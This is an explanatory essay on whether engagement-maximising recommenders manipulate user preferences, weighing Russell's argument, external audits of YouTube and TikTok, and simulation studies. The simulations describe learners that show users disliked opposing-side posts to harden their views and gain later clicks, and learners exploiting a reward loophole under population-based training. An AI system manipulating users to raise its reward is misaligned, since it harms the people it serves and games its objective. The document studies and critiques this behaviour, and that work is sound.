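# What audits of recommendation drift show about whether engagement-maximising recommenders manipulate user preferences

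## The prediction, the audits and why they seem to conflict

A recommender is a system that chooses which items, such as videos or posts, each user of a platform sees. Recommenders select what appears on YouTube's home page, in TikTok's For You feed and in much of Facebook, Instagram and X. Platforms train them largely on engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Several AI researchers have argued that a recommender trained this way could learn to change what its users want, because users with some tastes engage more than users with others. Other researchers have audited YouTube and TikTok from the outside. Some of the feeds they studied moved toward more extreme material, some moved toward the mainstream, and some hardly moved. Whether those audits are evidence against the prediction depends on what platforms train their recommenders to do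 and on what an audit can measure.

### How a recommender learns from engagement

The routine is fairly simple. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), boils it down to one question: what did people like this user do when they met posts like this one? The platform keeps a log of what appeared on each user's screen and what the user did about it. Engineers train a model on that log to predict, for any user and any item, how likely each kind of response is. The software then adds the predictions up into a score, roughly of this shape:

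score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × (expected viewing time) + …

The company sets the weights (the w's) to suit its business, and the items with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms selects videos. When a user opens the app or swipes, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It scores each one against a numerical profile of the user, inferred from past behaviour, and sends the top 10 to 20 to the phone. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. The other 280 are also informative, because each video fills the screen and a quick swipe is a response. X works on the same principle. When the company published its code in January 2026, PPC Land's *X's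 algorithm source code drops* reported that the system ranks everything by predicted probability of engagement rather than by hand-written rules.

Today's responses then become training data for the next version of the model, so the recommender learns from behaviour that its own earlier choices helped to produce. In *Soft Curriculum Learning for Optimizing Fresh and Generalized Recommendations*, Google engineers Bhadury, Rungta and colleagues (2026) describe one result in short-video models that train continuously. The system shows popular videos, people watch them, and the model receives yet more data about popular videos, so it becomes good at recommending those and poor at recommending everything else. When the engineers reweighted the training examples to counter this loop, engagement with the newest videos rose by 5.7% in a seven-day test. Such a loop can run without changing anyone's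 tastes, since people had been watching what they were offered and turned out to be willing to watch other things.

Companies care about longer-term goals than the next click, such as advertising revenue and whether people come back next month. According to Narayanan, they focus on engagement because engineers have no good way to trace the long-term effect of showing one post to one person, whereas they can measure engagement with every post within seconds.

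### Russell's argument and the request for evidence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known version of the prediction in *Human Compatible* (2019). He considers an algorithm that maximises click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. He thinks the better solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to learn what the user likes and supply it, because the system can get more clicks from someone whose clicks it can predict. He suggests that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this way. Since what people see affects what they later want, he argues, an algorithm that maximises clicks will learn to alter the user's mind, much as any other learner alters its surroundings to get more reward. *Algorithms that change us*, from Philosophies of Life, reproduces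 a longer extract in which Russell grants that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" and attributes their power to the billions of people they reach.

An invented example shows how a recommender could gain clicks by changing a user's tastes. Suppose a user with mixed tastes clicks on 5 of every 100 recommendations, however well the system knows them, and a user with one strong interest clicks on 8. Over 10,000 recommendations, the first user produces 500 clicks. Now suppose the system could turn the first kind of user into the second by showing them 1,000 recommendations that get only 3 clicks per 100. It would get 30 clicks from those and 720 from the remaining 9,000, for a total of 750. A system that counts later clicks would gain from changing the user, but one that maximises only the next click would avoid doing so, because the first 1,000 recommendations would get 3 clicks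 per 100 instead of 5.

Later researchers restated the idea in less political terms. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by predicting well or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, extend the idea from predictable tastes to tastes that are easier to satisfy. A taste might be easier to satisfy because the platform has more content that suits it, or because people who hold it strongly engage more than people who hold it weakly.

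The room for such gains is hard to estimate. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, and he blamed the low rates more on people's unpredictability than on bad algorithms. If he is right, a recommender that could make people predictable would have a great deal to gain. But these rates also suggest that years of training on engagement had not made people very predictable.

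Russell presented all this as something already happening. In April 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, for the evidence in a post titled *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021). He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described but doubted that current ones did. Changing people is hard, he reasoned, so any gain in predictability would be lost in the noise, and it would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. He also distinguished changes in preferences from changes in information. If a recommender introduces someone to a channel they had never heard of and they go on to watch all of it, their behaviour has changed and become more predictable, but they may have liked that sort of thing all along.

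Commenters replied with arguments and leads but no measurements. One of them, Flodorner, had found a paper in which Facebook used deep reinforcement learning, a method that can take later rewards into account, to decide when to send notifications. This suggested at least some planning ahead, though Flodorner could not tell whether a method without foresight would have worked as well. Ozzie Gooen cited anecdotes about people transformed by partisan news channels, and argued that a recommender that steers people to such channels would change them too. Freitas-Groff answered that those effects probably take prolonged exposure, so a recommender would have to suggest many videos to cause them, and the clicks on those videos would affect its reward far more than any later change in the viewer.

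The sharpest objection came from a commenter called reallyeli, who saw no reason to prefer Russell's explanation to a more mundane one: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks serves it. Viewers might well become more extreme as a result and click on even more of it, but the algorithm would not have learned to serve this content because it changed them. Reallyeli proposed testing this by giving the algorithm a choice between an item that many people will click on and one that fewer will click on but that polarises those who do. Only an algorithm that gains clicks by polarising users should pick the less popular item.

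Another commenter, nora, thought Russell's conclusion would follow if preferences are malleable in the required way and the algorithms are strong enough to detect it. She guessed that both conditions held. The thread ended without a study of either. A year later, Carroll and colleagues wrote that how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured".

### What the audits record

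Researchers outside the companies can seldom see the code or the training data, so they study behaviour. In a sock-puppet audit, they script automated accounts and record what the platform recommends to those accounts. In a browsing-log audit, they use data from tracking panels or donated histories to see what real people watched or visited.

The sock puppets in *Empire Amplifier* (2026) are automated browsers that open YouTube, search, watch videos and save every recommendation they meet on the home page, in search results, in the sidebar and in autoplay. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 68 sock-puppet accounts an interest and used a language model to judge whether each video matched it. The accounts watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second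 or two. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) explains that sock puppets are useful because they let the researcher see the algorithm's baseline without the effects of any real user's activity. Browsing logs, by contrast, show what people really did, but they mix the recommender's influence with people's own inclinations.

Audits of recommendation drift have produced conflicting findings. Pecher and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that early audits of YouTube found chains of recommendations leading toward more extreme videos, while more recent ones found them leading toward moderate and popular material. Audits around the 2024 US presidential election also conflicted. One found that recommendations tilted to the right even for accounts that had started on left-leaning videos, while another found that established accounts were mostly recommended content that matched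 their own politics. Differences in platform, year and method may explain some of the conflict, but Pecher and colleagues found large differences between topics even within a single audit.

The audit results seem at first to count against Russell. If engagement training pushes people toward extreme and predictable tastes, that should show up in what platforms recommend, and often it does not. Scott Alexander made roughly this argument in January 2020, in his Slate Star Codex review of *Human Compatible*. He thought the book relied on the popular story that YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers, and he cited recent studies which found that they did not tend to do so and might even do the reverse. He added that, by some accounts, older versions of the algorithm had been much worse and the studies had not covered them.

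Someone who accepts Russell's reasoning can answer that deployed recommenders are optimised over too short a horizon. The reward for changing a user arrives later, and a myopic recommender is trained only on the immediate response to each recommendation, so its training doesn't count that reward. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally myopic, but say that optimising for long-term engagement is a growing trend. If this answer is right, weak drift is roughly what one should expect from the systems that auditors have studied. The answer defends the reasoning but weakens the claim, which changes from a description of social media in 2019 to a warning about recommenders with longer horizons.

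A separate answer is that the audits measure the wrong thing. Russell's argument is about changes in people's minds, but the audits record feeds or viewing, and a script has no tastes for a recommender to alter. This objection is strong, but it doesn't particularly help Russell's case, because it weakens the alarming audits as well as the reassuring ones. A feed that fills up with extreme videos doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, since reallyeli's more mundane explanation predicts the same feed.

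### A change in the feed and a change in the person

Recommendation drift is a change over time in what an account is shown. Preference shift is a change over time in what a person would choose from the same set of items. Either can happen without the other.

A viewer's feed can drift while her taste stays the same. For example, a viewer who has always liked cooking and football equally might open a new account and happen to watch a few recipe videos in the first days. The recommender responds by showing her more of them, and within two weeks her feed goes from one cooking video in ten to seven in ten. Yet if she were offered the same ten videos on the first day and the last, half of them cooking and half football, she would pick the same ones both times.

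Now suppose that for months the feed holds steady at five cooking videos and five football videos in every ten. She grows fond of cooking and bored with football, perhaps because of the videos, or perhaps because she has moved in with someone who cooks. Offered the original menu again, she now picks only the recipes. An audit of the platform's recommendations would have missed this shift in her taste, because the recommendations stayed the same.

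The first half of this example is close to what happened on TikTok. When Pecher and colleagues gave accounts an interest in both cooking and a divisive topic, cooking videos soon crowded out nearly everything else the accounts were supposed to like. Because the accounts' instructions never changed, this result shows how TikTok's recommender behaved but could not have shown any effect on preferences.

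With real people the two are much harder to distinguish, as the experiment by Luo and colleagues shows. For a week in the spring of 2022, the Chinese platform gave a ranking boost to short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of users, and the platform switched it off for each user once one such video had appeared. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrity content, and that the feed adjusted once the reminders revealed it. If they are right, this was recommendation drift without a change in users' tastes.

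They may well be right, since a single clip of under thirty seconds is unlikely to give anyone a new taste. But several weeks of feeds with more celebrities followed, and those could have created some of the appetite that they went on to satisfy. Usage logs look much the same whether the feeds created that appetite or it already existed. *Recommended Selves* (2026) traces the general problem to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observing people's choices is not enough to establish what they prefer. To find out whether the sleepless users' preferences had changed, someone would have had to offer them and the untreated users the same set of videos and compare what each group picked.

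## State the claim so that evidence can bear on it

Suppose the Chinese platform had run that comparison, and the users who got the bedtime reminders had picked more celebrity videos from the same menu. It would then be clear that a recommender can change people's tastes. Russell's prediction goes further, because he also says which way tastes move and why. It contains four claims, roughly in order of strength, and each needs its own evidence:

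1. Recommenders change people's preferences. To test this, researchers need that kind of comparison, between similar people who have used different recommenders or none.
2. The change runs toward easily satisfied preferences. Here researchers also need to know beforehand which tastes produce the most engagement. Otherwise they could call any taste that people end up with easy to satisfy.
3. The change happens because it raises the recommender's reward. Evidence for this has to come from the recommender itself. If changing users stopped paying, it should start to recommend different things.
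4. The change is large. This takes a measure of size and a standard of comparison, such as how far people's tastes would have moved anyway.

Recommenders plausibly change preferences at least slightly, because people tend to grow fonder of things they meet often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. According to *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), the effect is well established, although much of the research used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who don't speak Japanese. If the effect also holds for videos and songs, even a shuffled playlist changes tastes a little.

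Users' tastes can also change a good deal when the recommender isn't rewarded for changing them. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a recommender that treats each user's tastes as fixed, although its recommendations change them. The more the algorithm relied on what it had already learned, instead of trying other items, the more it could polarise its users. It couldn't have planned this change, because it assumed that tastes don't change.

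Russell and reallyeli disagree over the claim about reward, since reallyeli thought that algorithms serve extreme content simply because people click on it. This claim is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because they can't retrain YouTube's recommender for a world in which viewers' tastes never change. Researchers have therefore studied it mostly in simulations, where they control the learner, the users and the reward.

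### Learners that change their own data

Most machine-learning methods assume that an algorithm's outputs don't affect the distribution of its input data, but recommenders break this assumption. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in that distribution caused by the algorithm's own outputs. A recommender's data are its users and their behaviour, and its recommendations can shift these data by affecting which users stay or by changing the users themselves.

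If a news site's inflammatory articles put off its moderate readers, its average reader becomes more extreme even though nobody has changed their mind. Losing users can raise a recommender's prediction score, just as a change in their tastes can. For example, a recommender that predicts the clicks of 50 readers with 80% accuracy and those of another 50 with 50% accuracy has an overall accuracy of 65%. If 40 of the less predictable readers leave, overall accuracy rises to 75%, although the recommender is no more accurate for either group. Only a change within the same person is a preference shift, so a study that compares a platform's audience in two different years could easily mistake a change in who uses the platform for a preference shift.

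Krueger and colleagues also distinguish three stages between an incentive and the behaviour it rewards. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner does so. For example, an incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. A myopic recommender gets no feedback on how its choices affect who comes back, so the incentive is not revealed. A learner that does get this feedback may still not pursue the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away, or because improving its predictions raises its score more.

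To find out what reveals such an incentive, they built a very small prediction problem, which they call a unit test. In every round the learner guesses two numbers, both drawn at random around zero, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing zero for both minimises the expected loss in that round. The loophole is that whenever the guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

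Suppose both numbers normally have variance 1. A learner that always guesses zero then has an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. One that guesses zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has an average loss of about 0 + (1 + 0.5²) = 1.25. The learner therefore has an incentive to use the loophole. But ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the guesses a little after each round to reduce that round's error, doesn't teach it to do so, because moving the second guess away from zero increases the error in the current round and reduces the error on the first number only in the next.

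Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a slower process that selects among the learners. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Selection depends only on scores, so a learner whose second guess happens to lie above 0.5 does well and gets copied. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often ended up using the loophole, even though nobody had changed the loss function or programmed any learner to look ahead.

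Making the learner myopic, so that it counts only the present reward, does not reliably prevent this. In another unit test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round, so a myopic learner should always defect. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, with all future reward ignored. In 3 of 5 runs it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. This happens because a learner that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates just after having cooperated, when rewards are good, so it attributes the benefit of the previous action to the present one.

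That result is weaker than it looks. Q-learning failed in 10 of a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five. It failed only when the researchers contrived its start, giving it a made-up memory of a bad defection and beginning the first round as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise it always learned to defect. The test does show that a horizon of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but the outer loop is the more realistic worry, because companies routinely compare versions of a model and keep the one that scores best.

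### The news simulation

The unit tests contain nothing that resembles a user, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, and types with more loyalty to the site arrive more often. A small neural network predicts which type of article this user will click, and the site puts an article of that type on top. The user then clicks according to their interests. Afterwards, users of that type become more interested in the topic of the top article, whatever it was, and their loyalty rises or falls depending on how much the article interested them.

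The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners that had their own copies of the site. In one condition, the learners just trained on clicks. In the other, every 10 steps, population-based training replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate. Both conditions used the same random seeds.

Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

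The extra shift appeared only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, learners trained with the outer loop showed less shift than those trained ordinarily. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can detect the incentive. They may be right, but accuracy is an unreliable way to sort learners here, because a learner's predictions will be accurate if its audience has become uniform. The 60% figure comes from a simulated world with ten kinds of article, so it can't serve as a threshold for YouTube.

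Users' interests changed in both conditions of this experiment, and Krueger and colleagues say that shift occurs in their environment "by construction". Someone who saw only the ordinary learners would find changing interests and a narrowing audience, and could wrongly conclude that the learners were exploiting their users. Only the added shift under the outer loop bears on the claim about reward, because it appeared when selection began to favour learners that had benefited from it.

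They also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that if a learner makes its users more predictable, the next learner gets the benefit. In both unit tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some cases with small populations and short intervals. In the news simulation it made no significant difference to the shift. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that setting because, as the copies of the site diverge, the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another.

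### From recommendation to preference to reward

In those experiments the pressure came from selection among many learners. A single learner can face the same pressure if its reward includes future clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) analyses this case with causal diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which others.

The recommender has a record of past recommendations and clicks but not of the user's opinions, which also affect future clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram of the problem therefore needs a variable for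 the user's hidden opinions, with an arrow from those opinions to future clicks. It also needs an arrow from recommendations to opinions, since what people read can change what interests them.

Once both arrows are in place, a recommendation can affect reward by two routes:

recommendation → click record → reward

recommendation → user's opinions → later click record → later reward

Designers want the upper route, in which the system gets clicks by finding things the user likes. The lower route is user tampering, and designers can't easily remove that route because a recommender with no record of how users respond couldn't learn anything about them.

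Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* for a recommender if it can influence the user's opinions and would gain reward by doing so. They say a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Roughly, learnable tampering means that the recommender has an incentive to tamper, and exploited tampering means that it pursues that incentive.

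The definition of exploitation is useful because it makes the claim about reward testable. Someone could cut the link between recommendations and tastes, retrain the recommender, and see whether its recommendations change. Taken literally, though, the definition is too broad. Suppose left-wing users become fonder of left-wing posts after seeing right-wing ones. A myopic recommender trained on these users would learn that left-wing posts do well with people who have just seen several right-wing ones. With the link cut, this pattern wouldn't exist, so the recommendations would differ, and the recommender would count as exploiting user tampering even though it had never given up clicks to change anyone's tastes. A recommender that accepts fewer clicks now in return for more later would be stronger evidence.

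The simulation in the same paper produced that result. A recommender makes 30 consecutive recommendations to one user, each time choosing a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point for each click. There are five users. The strong left-winger starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and 10% for each of the other two kinds. The moderate left-winger starts at 30% for left-wing posts, 25% for centrist ones and 10% for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the rest.

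People change according to one rule. When a partisan sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side goes up by a random factor, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

Showing the strong left-winger 30 left-wing posts yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Now assume, for illustration, that each right-wing post raises the user's left-wing click rate by a fifth. Four such posts take it from 40% to the maximum of 75%. Those four posts get about 0.4 clicks and the remaining 26 left-wing posts get 19.5, for a total of about 20. A recommender that maximises clicks therefore has an incentive to show the right-wing posts first.

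This time, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender in this world that gave future clicks almost full weight. Its only inputs were how many posts it had shown from each source and how many clicks those posts had received. With left-wing users, its behaviour had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which allowed it to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they did click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the rule doesn't affect, was shown suitable content throughout. The same phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

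The researchers compared this policy with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first ten steps, then sticks with whichever source has done best, and found that it earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their learner kept arriving at the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one did nearly as well. But they acknowledge that the crude policy also shows some polarising posts by chance. Ten random posts will include about three from the opposing side, and with the illustrative increase of a fifth per post, three would take the strong left-winger from 40% to 69%. The similar rewards therefore don't show that a recommender could do as well without hardening its users' preferences. It might also be hard to tell which policy had been used by examining users only at the end of the session.

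### Long-horizon and myopic recommenders compared

Carroll and colleagues asked how to measure the harm when a recommender changes its users' preferences. Engagement can't measure this harm, because a user whose tastes have been completely replaced may still be very engaged.

The simulation places tastes and items on a circle. The engagement value of an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's current taste, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Users choose from a feed with some randomness, favouring items that suit their tastes. Their tastes then shift according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people choose their preferences. Users lean toward tastes they expect to be convenient, given what they think the feed will offer next. A user who sees mostly one kind of content expects more of it and gradually comes to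 like it.

Carroll and colleagues also made the simulated users choose more consistently at 80 degrees on the circle, and even more so at 270 degrees. Consistent users pick well-matched items more often and so produce more engagement. A recommender would therefore gain most by moving users to 270 degrees, far from where they all start, near 130 degrees.

To judge how far a recommender has changed people, we need to know how their tastes would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ideally we would observe users who could survey all content and fully control how their tastes developed. No such users exist, so the researchers use a random recommender as a stand-in and call the changes under it natural preference shifts. In the simulation, a random feed leaves tastes fairly spread out, with a drift toward 80 degrees.

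They then scored the items users chose under each policy against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have had under the random recommender. The scores are totals per simulated user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Policy | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
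| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But judged by users' original tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The policy had changed their tastes so that they were enthusiastic about things they would not have wanted at first.

The myopic policy shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. In this model, then, the longer horizon explains only part of the shift under the long-horizon policy.

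The penalised policy was trained on all three scores, weighted equally. It kept users much closer to both their initial tastes and their natural shifts. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, which seems generous, since a company that earns money from engagement would notice it. Engagement was 5.28, about 30% below that of the unpenalised long-horizon policy and lower even than that of the myopic one.

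The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. Comparing people with their former selves counts every new interest as damage, and Carroll and colleagues say they wouldn't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes static. The random recommender avoids this problem, but in their model people also adapt to whatever a random feed contains. It therefore shows how preferences change when nobody selects the content, not how they would change if people didn't use a feed.

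*Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures influence as the distance between a person's expected preferences under a given system and under a reference policy, summed over time. The appropriate reference policy depends on cultural and developmental context, and in some contexts it may be minimal intervention. Where preferences can't be observed, the paper suggests comparing the choices people would make in one fixed situation. This is the same-menu comparison with a stated reference policy.

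### Are the results built into the simulated users?

Each of these simulations includes users whom the recommender can change to increase its reward. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, interest in the top article always goes up. Kasirzadeh and Evans's partisans click more after seeing the other side's posts, and they never get annoyed and leave. Carroll and colleagues put a high-reward spot on the circle and acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive. A sceptic can fairly object that the researchers built in a reward for changing users and then reported that the learner had found it.

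Other assumptions about users can give quite different results. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by Kasirzadeh and Evans's work, simulates political beliefs on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). Users move toward posts near their position and away from posts from the opposite side, and they may leave for good if they get too many poor recommendations. Sparr trained a deep Q-learning recommender that earned a point for each click and lost a point whenever a user left.

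This learner made up to 500 recommendations per user but changed beliefs little on average. Users gathered around two moderate positions, near the peaks in the population's initial views, and fewer held extreme views than before. However, the two groups ended up somewhat further apart. The learner's click rate was 60%, about the same as the 61% for a simple hand-written rule that found each user's favourite kind of post and kept recommending it.

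Strong shifts came only from rewards that Sparr had designed to produce them. When only clicks on far-left and far-right posts counted, the learner first won users over with posts close to their own views and then moved them to about −0.8 or 0.8 on the scale. Its overall click rate was 59%, so polarised users clicked no more than the others had. In Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends mainly on how close a post is to the user's position, and users are about equally easy to please at any position. Moving them therefore gains few extra clicks, which is probably why the ordinary learner left people more or less where they were.

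Real users might also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who notice their opinions drifting and respond by using the platform less. In one case, a user who is firmly against something keeps getting articles in favour of it. If the user gradually cuts back, their opinion returns to where it began. They can do better still by cutting back only enough to keep the drift within limits they accept. A recommender that changes such a user loses some of the engagement it is rewarded for. Changes in taste may also wear off. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* considers hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to get used to things, alongside mere exposure. If enthusiasm for a new kind of video fades within a week, a recommender that gave up clicks to create it may never get them back.

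*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general reason for caution. It reviewed four simulations of whether recommenders narrow people's tastes. Their conclusions appeared to contradict one another, and nobody could say why, because the studies differed in how users behaved, how the recommender worked and how narrowing was defined. The paper also replicated one of the four, with a seemingly harmless change to which pairs of users were compared. The change affected one line of code among hundreds, but some recommenders went from appearing to make users more alike than an ideal recommender would to appearing to make them less alike.

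Winecoff and colleagues think simulations can be useful, and they compare the better ones to laboratory experiments, which leave out most of the world to isolate one cause. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation, which is highly unrealistic but demonstrated that a single preference about one's neighbours is enough to segregate a whole city. A simulation meant to predict what will happen in a particular place needs measurements from that place. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers calibrated a physical model of San Francisco Bay with data from the bay before using it to assess a proposed dam in the 1950s.

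The three simulations of preference shift are of Schelling's kind. Together with Sparr's result, they support the claim that standard training methods can find and use an opportunity to shift preferences, without instructions to do so, if three conditions hold: some tastes yield more engagement, recommendations can move people toward those tastes without too large a loss, and the learner's horizon or an outer loop includes the later gain. This answers one of the doubts raised on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Freitas-Groff expected the gain to be lost in the noise, but only for small simulated worlds in which the gain is large and the noise is modest. The researchers assumed the direction of the change and chose the numbers on which its size depends. No simulation can show whether the recommenders that companies deploy have a long enough horizon.

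### What each strategy would leave in a feed

The simulations are also useful to auditors, because different ways of gaining engagement should produce different feeds.

The ordinary feedback loop narrows a feed around what the user liked at the start. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary of research at Facebook, describes a model that assumes people come to like recommendations that suit them slightly more and the rest slightly less. Even when this effect is mild, the model never reaches a stable state. A small initial preference for one category leads to feeds with more and more of it, while whatever the user disliked at first gradually disappears. This happens even though the recommender in the model doesn't optimise over a long horizon.

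They also ran an experiment on a real video platform, lowering the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for users who had been seeing a lot of them. Overall engagement rose by 2%. If showing these users so many of those videos had been increasing engagement, showing fewer should have reduced it. The concentration looks more like an error that the feedback loop had reinforced.

Under user tampering of the kind that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated, the feed would turn for a while to content that the user rarely clicks on, then return to content from the user's own side. Exploration can look similar, since a recommender that is still learning a user's tastes also shows them things they don't like. But exploration should cover many topics and taper off as the recommender collects data on the user. Tampering would continue with one kind of content after the user had repeatedly passed it over,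 and only with users whose response to it leads to more clicks later. A scripted account with a partisan's click record might detect this, because the simulated recommender acts only on that record and would show the account the same run of opposing posts as it would show a real partisan.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the feed moves away from the user's initial taste and stays away. If one kind of content yields the most engagement from everybody, accounts with different interests should all drift toward it. Simply recommending popular videos would have the same effect, so either explanation fits the TikTok audit, where cooking videos crowded out other interests. The drift toward moderate, popular videos in the reassuring YouTube audits is evidence against Russell's suggestion that extreme tastes are the predictable ones, but not against the broader idea that recommenders favour easily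 satisfied preferences. Mainstream tastes may be the easiest to satisfy. Unless researchers establish in advance which tastes are easy to satisfy, a believer in the broader idea can claim drift in either direction as support.

If a recommender drove away unpredictable users, no single feed might show it, except perhaps through recommendations that stay poor for certain kinds of people until they give up. The evidence would be in who leaves, so a study that follows only people who keep using the platform would miss it.

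## Check whether deployed recommenders look far enough ahead

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users hardened their views after a handful of posts, so a recommender that looked 30 posts ahead had plenty of time to benefit from the change. Real tastes probably change more slowly. The slower the change, the further ahead a recommender has to look to gain anything from causing it, and a short calculation shows how far.

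### When changing a user pays

Suppose that shifting a user's tastes takes k recommendations. Each of these gets c less engagement than the recommender could have had by showing the user something they already like. Once the shift is complete, every recommendation gets d more engagement than before. A learner that counts the next H recommendations equally loses ck during the shift and gains d(H − k) after it. The shift pays if

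d(H − k) > ck, or equivalently H > k(1 + c/d).

In the earlier invented example of a user with mixed tastes, k is 1,000, c is 0.02 and d is 0.03, so the horizon has to exceed about 1,667 recommendations. Over 1,500 recommendations, the change would have reduced total clicks. For Kasirzadeh and Evans's strong left-winger, with the illustrative figures used before, k is 4, c is 0.3 and d is 0.35, so the recommender has a net gain in clicks by the eighth post.

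Many learners have no fixed horizon. They use a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward that arrives n recommendations later by γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a click ten recommendations away counts for about a third of a click now. If the learner adds up rewards endlessly in this way, the loss and the gain are

loss = c(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

gain = d(γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + …) = dγᵏ/(1 − γ)

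The gain is larger if γᵏ > c/(c + d), where γ is the discount factor. When c equals d, a reward k recommendations away must count for more than half as much as the same reward now.

If someone watches 50 videos a day and their tastes would take 30 days to shift, the shift takes 1,500 videos. With c equal to d, the recommender needs a horizon of more than 3,000 videos, or 60 days, to gain from the shift. If it instead discounts rewards over an infinite horizon, it needs a discount factor above 0.99954. A learner that counts rewards only until the end of the current session would count the losses but none of the gains, so training would not favour starting the shift.

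The calculation is crude because it assumes that the whole gain arrives at once on day 31. If c equals d and engagement instead climbs steadily during the month, from c below its old level to d above it, the early losses and later gains cancel out by day 30. With the original timing, if c were a tenth of d, the recommender would need 33 days instead of 60 to make up the loss. But new tastes may fade, and when c equals d, a taste that took a month to create has to last more than a month to produce a net gain. None of these changes makes a month-long shift worthwhile for a recommender that looks only one session ahead.

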